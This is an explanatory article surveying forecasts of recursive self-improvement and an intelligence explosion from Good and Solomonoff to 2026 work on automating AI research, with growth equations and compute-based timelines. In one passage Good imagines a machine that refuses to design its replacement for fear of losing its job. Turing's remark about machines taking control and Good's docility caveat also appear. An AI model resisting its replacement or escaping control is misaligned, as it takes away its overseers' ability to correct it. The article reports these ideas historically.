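# Forecasts of a self-improving algorithm that surpasses human intelligence

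## What the forecast says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and its predicted result is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Mathematicians, computer scientists and futurologists have predicted such an event since the 1950s, and many have put a date on it. The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

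In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly. The term covers a system that edits its own files and one that builds a wholly new successor, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is already happening. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. An intelligence explosion is far more extreme. They define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less.

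Defenders of the forecast give two main reasons why the loop would not stop near the human level. The first is that software is easy to copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Current systems produce roughly 500,000 tokens in a research run of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives a workforce of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, assuming expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's. The second reason is physical. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers says the human brain is unlikely to be close to the limits of what physics allows.

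### Four claims in one

A dated forecast of this kind combines four claims:

1. AI reaches the human level by a certain date.
2. AI at that level can do the work of improving AI.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier to achieve.
4. This continues for long enough to carry machines far beyond humans.

Someone can accept the first and reject the others. Chalmers made a similar division to show opponents which premise they had to deny. In his version, there will first be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He added that a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention could block any of these steps.

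In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He calculates that a thousandfold gain in machine intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, but twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. He also stresses that the growth has to last while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, and many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. Rapid progress today is therefore some evidence for the third claim but little for the fourth.

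The second and third claims come apart as well. In a survey of research on self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that a more capable agent is not necessarily better at producing further improvements. A coding agent might learn to fix twice as many bugs while the procedure that updates it stays exactly as it was. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could weaken the loop even when AI does all the research:

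- Good ideas get harder to find.
- Experiments need compute and data.
- Some tasks may resist automation.
- Some steps simply take time, such as training runs that last three months or more.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some of them because of their work on this subject, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The interviews do show that it is common among people who have thought about the subject to accept that AI could improve itself recursively but doubt that this would lead to explosive growth.

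### The meanings of "singularity"

Many writers call the predicted event "the singularity", a word that has caused much confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg found nine meanings of the word in the literature and three major groupings among them.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Sandberg links this sense to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It does not require self-improving AI.
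- **A limit to prediction.** Change becomes so rapid, or minds so superior to ours appear, that nobody can foresee what follows. Sandberg links this sense to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.
- **An intelligence explosion.** Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in the loop that Good described, and superintelligence results. Chalmers takes this to be the core sense of the word.

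A 2007 blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with superintelligent AI, had already treated these as three schools of thought. The schools are hard to reconcile. In its strong form, the first holds that change follows smooth curves that a forecaster could extrapolate, while the second holds that extrapolation fails.

Sandberg's other six meanings are self-improving technology of any kind, the arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, and infinite progress. The S-curve meaning is nearly the opposite of the popular one, because acceleration ends at the midpoint. Infinite progress means that a quantity goes to infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think it plausible.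 He adds that a singularity in any of these senses might be confined to one system or a small group, or might involve the whole economy, and that it might happen as fast as computers operate or as slowly as historical change.

People still confuse different meanings of "singularity". By August 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had announced that the singularity had arrived, and *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that two South African experts agreed on the test for it but not on whether it had been met. In October the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until humans struggle to keep up. That description fits accelerating change, though he also quoted Vinge on a point where "our models must be discarded". Clark also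 co-wrote the September paper by Chan and colleagues, which states that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. This is compatible with his claim that the singularity has begun only because accelerating change and an intelligence explosion are different things.

### The growth equation

The third claim has a standard mathematical form, which Ord takes as his starting point:

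dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r determines how the speed depends on the capability already reached. Doubling A doubles the speed if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

If A starts at 1 and k is 0.2 a year, capability initially grows at 20% a year whatever the value of r, and the paths separate later.

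| Years elapsed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the last row. When r is 0.5, the first doubling takes 4.1 years and the second takes 5.9. When r is 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes about 3.5 years. When r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 2.9 years and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

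After one year, however, the three paths differ by only about 2%, which is less than any realistic error in measuring capability, so early data would hardly distinguish a fizzle from an explosion. Ord goes further and argues that if the equation can take other forms, no finite amount of data can settle whether growth is heading for infinity.

Machines can also overtake humans without an intelligence explosion. Even when r is 0 and capability rises in a straight line, it eventually passes any fixed level. The human range may be narrow enough for machines to cross it quickly, and Sandberg cites Vinge's prediction that computers will be only briefly as smart as humans.

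Whether r exceeds 1 in AI research depends on two opposing effects. Economists often write the growth of ideas as dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, the exponent on A is below 1 and the growth rate falls. But if AI does the research, L equals the available compute times the AI's efficiency. Better software then enlarges the research workforce, so the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues use r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β, which also has a threshold of 1. Estimates of that ratio for AI research are still very uncertain.

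In this derivation A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour, which is not quite an explosion in intelligence. Ord concedes that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale affects how fast progress appears to be. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale used to rate players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is logarithmic.

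The infinity in the last column marks the point where the model stops applying. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, where infinities show that the theory no longer applies. In 1960, for example, von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and found that it reached infinity in 2026. The title of their article included the exact date, Friday 13 November. According to Sandberg, the curve stopped fitting the data after 1970.

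Two kinds of limit could constrain the growth of AI. Capability may have a ceiling, which physics, the hardware, the algorithms or the training data might impose. Each round of self-improvement also takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If that time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any span of years, and since each adds a finite amount, A stays finite however large the gains. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a time. Ord finds it plausible that growth will accelerate as machines replace human researchers, then become a steady but very fast exponential, and finally plateau. That would be an intelligence explosion by most definitions, though it would involve no mathematical singularity.

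### Compute, timelines and takeoff

Many forecasters derive their dates from compute, the amount of calculation available to build or run an AI system. Because better algorithms get the same result from less compute, forecasters also use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Chan and colleagues cite recent estimates that software advances alone halve the compute needed to train a system of a given ability about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a company's effective compute would grow more than sixfold in a year with no new chips, and more than twelvefold if the company doubled its stock of chips. Effective compute is an imperfect measure of ability, however. Ord doubts that even an unlimited amount would make current kinds of system good at tasks where there is no clear way to rate the answers.

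Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes intelligence explosions by three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training new models takes less time than building the factories needed for chip production. In a software-only intelligence explosion, better algorithms drive progress while the stock of chips stays nearly fixed.

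A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Forecasters need to state the level because "human-level AI" may mean a match for the average person, as in Chalmers's first premise, for a competent worker across most mental tasks, or for the best expert in every field. They usually give a spread of dates and summarise it by the median, the date by which they see a 50% chance of arrival. Surveys take the middle answer among the respondents. Thorstad cites a survey of highly cited AI researchers in which the middle answers were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. A median of 2050 also means a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives later or never, so if 2050 passes without it, that would refute a flat prediction for 2050 but not this forecast.

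Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a takeoff forecast estimates how long that transition would last. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. In Bostrom's model, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. By 17.9 months machines are a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and the curve runs off to infinity at month 18. None of these figures implies a calendar year for takeoff.

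Someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late and still expect a quick takeoff from there to superintelligence. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought superintelligence might reasonably follow within years, but allowed decades to be cautious. The takeoff period begins only when human-level AI exists, so if human-level AI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, the takeoff forecast remains untested.

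## The first forecasts, 1951 to 1985

In 1951 the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The remark appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a history of such ideas that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser posted under the name lukeprog. The passage doesn't say when machines would begin to think, so the forecast has no date to check.

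Two years earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had described something closer to recursive self-improvement. In lectures on automata (self-operating machines), he argued that a machine below a certain critical size can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that size, each machine might build a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive". He was discussing complexity and reproduction, and did not mention intelligence in this passage.

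### Good's argument and his dates

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, lectured at IBM in December 1958 on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). In it, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989 if counted from 1959. The guess applied only if somebody built such a brain within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not. He thought that once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow.

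His reasons were mostly about hardware. He counted the human cortex's roughly five billion neurons as an argument against early success, but he thought electronic components might be small, cheap and a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also reasoned that engineers could select designs intelligently, unlike evolution, which had been blind and wasteful. Programs on ordinary computers had also begun to simulate intelligence with limited success.

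Good expected the change to be sudden. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it neared a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having many superb ones. He therefore wanted researchers to keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described the route in more detail. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The lizard's handicap is its small brain, so with many times the money, engineers could probably scale the design up to a human baby, and with a small percentage more, to a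 baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance far faster after that than it ever had.

Good used the time evolution took as a measure of how hard the engineering would be. By that measure, going beyond a lizard's intelligence would take only larger machines and more money. He saw two ways this could fail. A brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries sometimes do when they grow too large. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. If it did, machines would retrieve information and translate languages but produce mostly uninspired work, and the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women".

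Good guessed that the date would be 1978. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). He added that he might have overestimated the cost, because electronic components would work so much faster than neurons.

The best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Good drafted in 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to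 tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition implies the early steps but not the explosion. Each machine could design a better successor, yet each improvement could be smaller or take longer than the one before, as when r is below 1 in the previous section's growth equation. Good's "unquestionably" is justified only if the gains stay large and keep coming quickly.

Good's definition also starts with a machine already far above the human level. He used an argument about cost to explain how engineers could build one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if somebody could build such a machine, spending twice as much would fairly probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He also considered a machine that refused to design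 its replacement for fear of losing its job, and suggested that its owners could let it improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

### What Good assumed about hardware and the brain

Good calculated that simulating all of a person's neurons at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion. Another writer had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good used this as a unit of value. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, but he doubted that funders would provide more than a thousandth of one Keynes, or £100 million, and even that might be hard to raise before the machine existed. He hoped that people and computers working closely together would do well enough by about 1980 to attract large grants.

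By that year he also expected large computers to run at a billion pulses a second, a speed they did not reach until about 2000. Even at that speed, he thought a machine would probably have to do an enormous number of things at once, as the brain does. He called this "ultraparallel" working and suggested achieving it with tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two artificial neurons would be connected if they shared a frequency, and the machine would learn by tuning them more accurately. He acknowledged that reliable components might make ultraparallel working unnecessary, since the brain has to use part of its capacity to compensate for unreliable neurons.

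Good's theory of the brain modified that of the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which thoughts correspond to groups of neurons that fire together, called cell assemblies. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, and proposed that they hold memories and the meanings of statements. This mattered for the forecast because it suggested that a large neural network with the right settings could learn the meaning of language from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so designers would not have to work it out themselves.

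Good concluded from this that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He described his conclusions as primarily opinions, and the neuron counts and prices do not determine a date. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected the machine within a few decades. According to Muehlhauser, he gave a date of about 1994 in that paper, give or take ten years.

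| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 |

Nobody had built such a machine by 2000, or by 2004, when the last of these ranges ended. Good had also lengthened his forecast, from sixteen years ahead in 1962 to twenty-four years ahead in 1970. In 1965 he gave such a machine a probability of more than a half, so a single miss does not refute that forecast, but it does count against his judgement of the odds.

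In the late 1990s, according to Nick Bostrom's article *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the US government ordered a computer that could perform three trillion operations a second, for work on nuclear weapons. It cost $94 million, close to Good's 1959 figure without adjusting for inflation, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person. Good predicted the design of AI systems more accurately than the dates. The leading systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips and handle language very well, although they are not connected by radio.

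### Other forecasts of the period

Like Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that machines would not stop at the human level. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes him as calling it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to him the more dramatic forecast that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years, reach genius level a few months later, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

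Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt this quotation. Minsky vehemently denied it, and another researcher who had spent time with the journalist said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. The journalist also got Turing's first name wrong.

Good was more optimistic than most computer scientists by this time. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them in Britain and America, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Published forecasts then became rare. A collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. It omits a 1985 paper in which Ray Solomonoff wrote down equations for the feedback and solved them, which Good had not done in his own forecasts.

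### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, where artificial intelligence got its name. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, writes in a biography of him, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), that in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a general method of prediction that weighs the programs that could have produced the data. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he divided the history of AI into seven milestones, the first of which had already passed.

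| Milestone | What it consists of | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
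| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's, in the fields the machine was designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years from the starting point of his equations |

If milestone B had come almost at once and every later step had been quick, human-level machines could have existed by the mid-1990s. If B took the full 50 years and C and D took another ten, these machines would arrive in the late 2040s. They could arrive even later, since "as little as" allows for longer delays.

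Solomonoff considered milestone B, the general theory, the critical bottleneck. The theory had to cover how a machine learns, how it devises and tests new concepts, how it stores information, and what computers it should run on. Too few people were working on it, and commercial success was drawing bright graduate students into expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's stated rules in a narrow field. He doubted that such programs could reach the later milestones, because they imitate conscious reasoning and much interesting human thought is probably unconscious. A very large collection of them might superficially resemble milestone E without any general theory behind it.

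Milestone C is the simplest form of recursive self-improvement, and the evidence in 1985 was discouraging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields, but Lenat had been unable to get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff reported that Lenat was still optimistic.

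Solomonoff thought learning was essential for milestone D. A word's meaning changes with context, often subtly, and programming every variation by hand would be too much work. He proposed teaching the machine simple sentences first and harder ones later. Once it could read, it would have access to the world's electronic databases, and its abilities could grow very rapidly.

### The equations

Solomonoff's forecast of an explosion begins after milestone E. He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were advancing computer science. Training the first human-level machine would be very expensive, but the second would cost little to train because engineers could copy the contents of the first one's memory. In about ten years they could have ten thousand machines, enough to match the human community.

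The price of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the size of the computer science community determined this rate. If adding machines to the community doubled its size, prices would halve every two years. Cheaper hardware would make it possible to add more machines, and prices would then fall even faster.

In his equations, c is the size of the community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when the community is entirely human. R is the yearly spending on machines. One unit of money would buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices.

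dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows each year by whatever that year's spending buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant A is unrelated to the capability A in the earlier growth equation. Its value is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733, so that x would double every four years if c stayed at 1.

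The second equation can also be written as dx/dt = Acx. Dividing it by the first removes both time and x from the right-hand side:

dx/dc = Ac/R

Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives the cheapness of computing as a function of the size of the community:

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

Putting this back into the first equation leaves a single equation for the community:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

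At first the squared term is zero and the community grows at the rate R. Once c exceeds 1, the squared term adds to the growth and eventually dominates it. The equation then behaves like the growth equation of the previous section with r equal to 2. Each doubling of c takes about half as long as the one before, so c reaches infinity at a definite date if R is above zero.

| R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact time to infinity |
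|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

His printed times are all too long by little more than a tenth of a year. Cutting the budget to a hundredth of its size delays the infinity by only 17 years, because prices keep falling meanwhile.

To put dates on his equations, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in 40 years. By 2025, a brain-equivalent machine would cost $10,000 and ten thousand of them $100 million. He made that the starting point of the equations. Spending ten million dollars a year corresponds to an R of 0.1, so the "infinity point" would come 11 years later, in 2036. This date holds only if the program that milestone E requires exists by 2025.

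Most of the growth on this path comes at the end. The machines match the human community after 5.3 years, in 2030. The combined community reaches ten times its original size late in 2034 and a hundred times late in 2035, about six weeks before its size becomes infinite.

Solomonoff relied only on the factor of a hundred, which he thought was enough to reach milestone G. To illustrate the milestone, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and large computers all arriving in a single year. He hoped the machines could explain new technologies and predict the results of social policies. But he warned that publishing a prediction can change the outcome, and that people might not use even good predictions wisely.

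### Solomonoff's doubts

Solomonoff pointed out that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations have broken down. He thought the weakest assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling. It had done so until then only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to cut the cost by several more orders of magnitude, but expecting it to fall further rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

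He added two afterthoughts when it was too late to change the paper. The first was that his price for brain-equivalent hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the starting point by about 6 to 13 years if the price halved every four years. The second was that his estimate of how large a machine was needed to match the community might be too high by at least the same factor and probably much more. Human scientists can share their ideas only through slow channels such as speech, whereas every part of one large machine would have rapid access to every other part. On balance, these corrections would bring the date forward.

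The second afterthought conflicts with the economists' equation for ideas in the previous section, where researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Solomonoff's main model already assumes no duplication. His second equation is the economists' equation with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0, so twice as many researchers make twice the progress and ideas never get harder to find. Later models of the same form differ mainly in the values they use for λ and β. He also left out delays, so in his equations a cheaper chip is available as soon as somebody has thought of it.

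The feedback in the equations comes entirely from falling hardware prices. The machines become cheaper and more numerous, but no individual machine becomes more intelligent. The equations therefore produce the infinity without self-improvement in the sense of milestone C, where a machine finds better ways to think.

### How his assumptions compare with what happened

The estimate of ten million dollars for a computer to match a brain was probably far too low. It implied a price of about a million dollars by 1998. At the price of the nuclear weapons computer mentioned above, a million dollars bought roughly 30 billion operations a second. Later forecasters have mostly estimated that the brain performs ten trillion or more, about 300 times as many. Solomonoff's own correction, by a factor of ten at most, is too small to make up the difference.

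On the other hand, computing became cheaper much faster than he assumed. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a mainframe from 1954. If prices had halved every four years, the same money would have bought only about 40,000 times as much computing over those 61 years. The phone's speed alone far exceeds that gain, and the phone also costs a tiny fraction of what a mainframe did.

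These two errors partly offset each other. If the brain performs ten trillion operations a second and prices halved every two years after 1998, brain-equivalent hardware would have cost about $310 million in 1998 and $27,000 in 2025, not far from Solomonoff's $10,000. Higher estimates of the brain's capacity make the match worse.

Hardware for ten thousand artificial researchers now seems well within reach. On the assumptions described earlier, Chan and colleagues roughly estimated 20 million for OpenAI alone, two thousand times what milestone F requires.

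Software is harder to compare with Solomonoff's list. Machines can now read almost any English text, so they have reached milestone D. AI systems also write most of the code at the companies that build them, which meets a loose reading of milestone C. He was right that machines would have to learn language instead of having it programmed into them, but he seems to have been wrong that a general theory of problem solving would have to come first. Both advances came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without such a theory.

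## Forecasts from the falling price of computing, 1988 to 2003

Solomonoff had guessed the price of a computer as powerful as a brain. The forecasters who followed him tried to calculate when such a computer would exist. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, extended the trend in how much computing a dollar buys, and found the year when the two would match. Ray Kurzweil later used the same method for his better-known forecasts.

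The result is an estimate of when the hardware will be available. To treat it as a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to assume that somebody will have written suitable programs by then.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs do a similar job, so he could compare the two. As Moravec (1998) explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the calculation has four steps:

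1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina.
4. Matching the brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

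The third step is the least secure, because it assumes that all nerve tissue does the same amount of computing per unit of volume. The journal published replies from Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Moravec answered that the error could go either way. Evolution may have perfected the retina because vision is so important, or the need to keep it thin and transparent may have limited it.

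He also defended using volume instead of the number of neurons, since two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one that is twice as large. By Sandberg's figures, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg himself calculated 10 billion MIPS from the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex. The highest of these estimates is 10,000 times the lowest, but because growth is exponential, the whole range shifts the date by only about 13 years if computing power doubles every year, or 20 years if it doubles every 18 months.

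Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were ten times as powerful, one three-hundredth would fit equally well.

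The estimate also assumes very efficient programs. It allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Programmers would instead have to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

### Moravec's dates

By 1998 Moravec had been making such forecasts for twenty years. In 1978 he projected that brain-equivalent hardware would be cheap within ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, according to an essay reproduced on the wiki page *Moore's Law*.

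In his 1998 article, Moravec applied a stricter test of affordability, asking when a computer with the power of a brain would cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers already had a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to exceed the brain within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

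By his account, the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. A typical AI program had about 500 MIPS to run on in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings, so the forecast date depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Year in which 500 MIPS becomes 100 million |
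|---|---|
| 12 months | About 2016 |
| 18 months | About 2024 |
| 24 months | About 2033 |

Moravec forecast the 2020s and expected home computers to have the necessary power before 2030. His dates allow for some slowing from the pace of the late 1990s.

He allowed more time for machines that could do everything people do. He compared computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He wrote that at the current rate the flood would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. But in a reply to a critic that April, he described himself as working patiently "towards AI around 2020". His writings that year therefore support dates for human-level AI that are almost thirty years apart.

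### Bostrom's range

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he wrote in 1997 and published the following year, took Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as the lower estimate. For an upper estimate he counted signals between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. He projected future speeds from that figure using Moore's law, the trend for processors to double in power every year or two.

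| Operations a second | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 |

These dates are for the world's best supercomputers, and Bostrom thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer. He also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and both of the later dates fall after that.

Unlike Moravec, Bostrom made a separate estimate for software. He expected programmers to copy the brain's way of learning, which would require its learning rules, its initial structure and a supply of sensory input. Cameras and microphones could provide the input. The initial structure might be fairly simple, because the cortex is so adaptable. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features.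 Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to do this in about fifteen years, by 2012.

He expected superintelligence soon afterwards, partly because AIs would help to build better AIs. He also argued that if hardware kept doubling in speed every 18 months, a human-level program would think twice as fast after 18 months, even if its software never improved. Like Solomonoff, he pointed out that machines could copy what others had learned.

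The article made a case for superintelligence in the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Vinge's window

Vinge had already connected the hardware trend to a runaway, in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. As Vinge (1993) wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, there were four routes to an intelligence greater than any human's:

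- A computer becomes "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, does the same.
- People become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware. Vinge based his forecast mainly on steady hardware progress and expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

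No such event happened before 2005, and as of December 2026 the window has four years left. Even when it closes, the forecast will be hard to score because Vinge gave no probability, and "surprised" could mean that he saw a 5% chance of missing the window or a 25% chance. The third route also has a low threshold. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so the clearer test of the forecast is whether the runaway follows.

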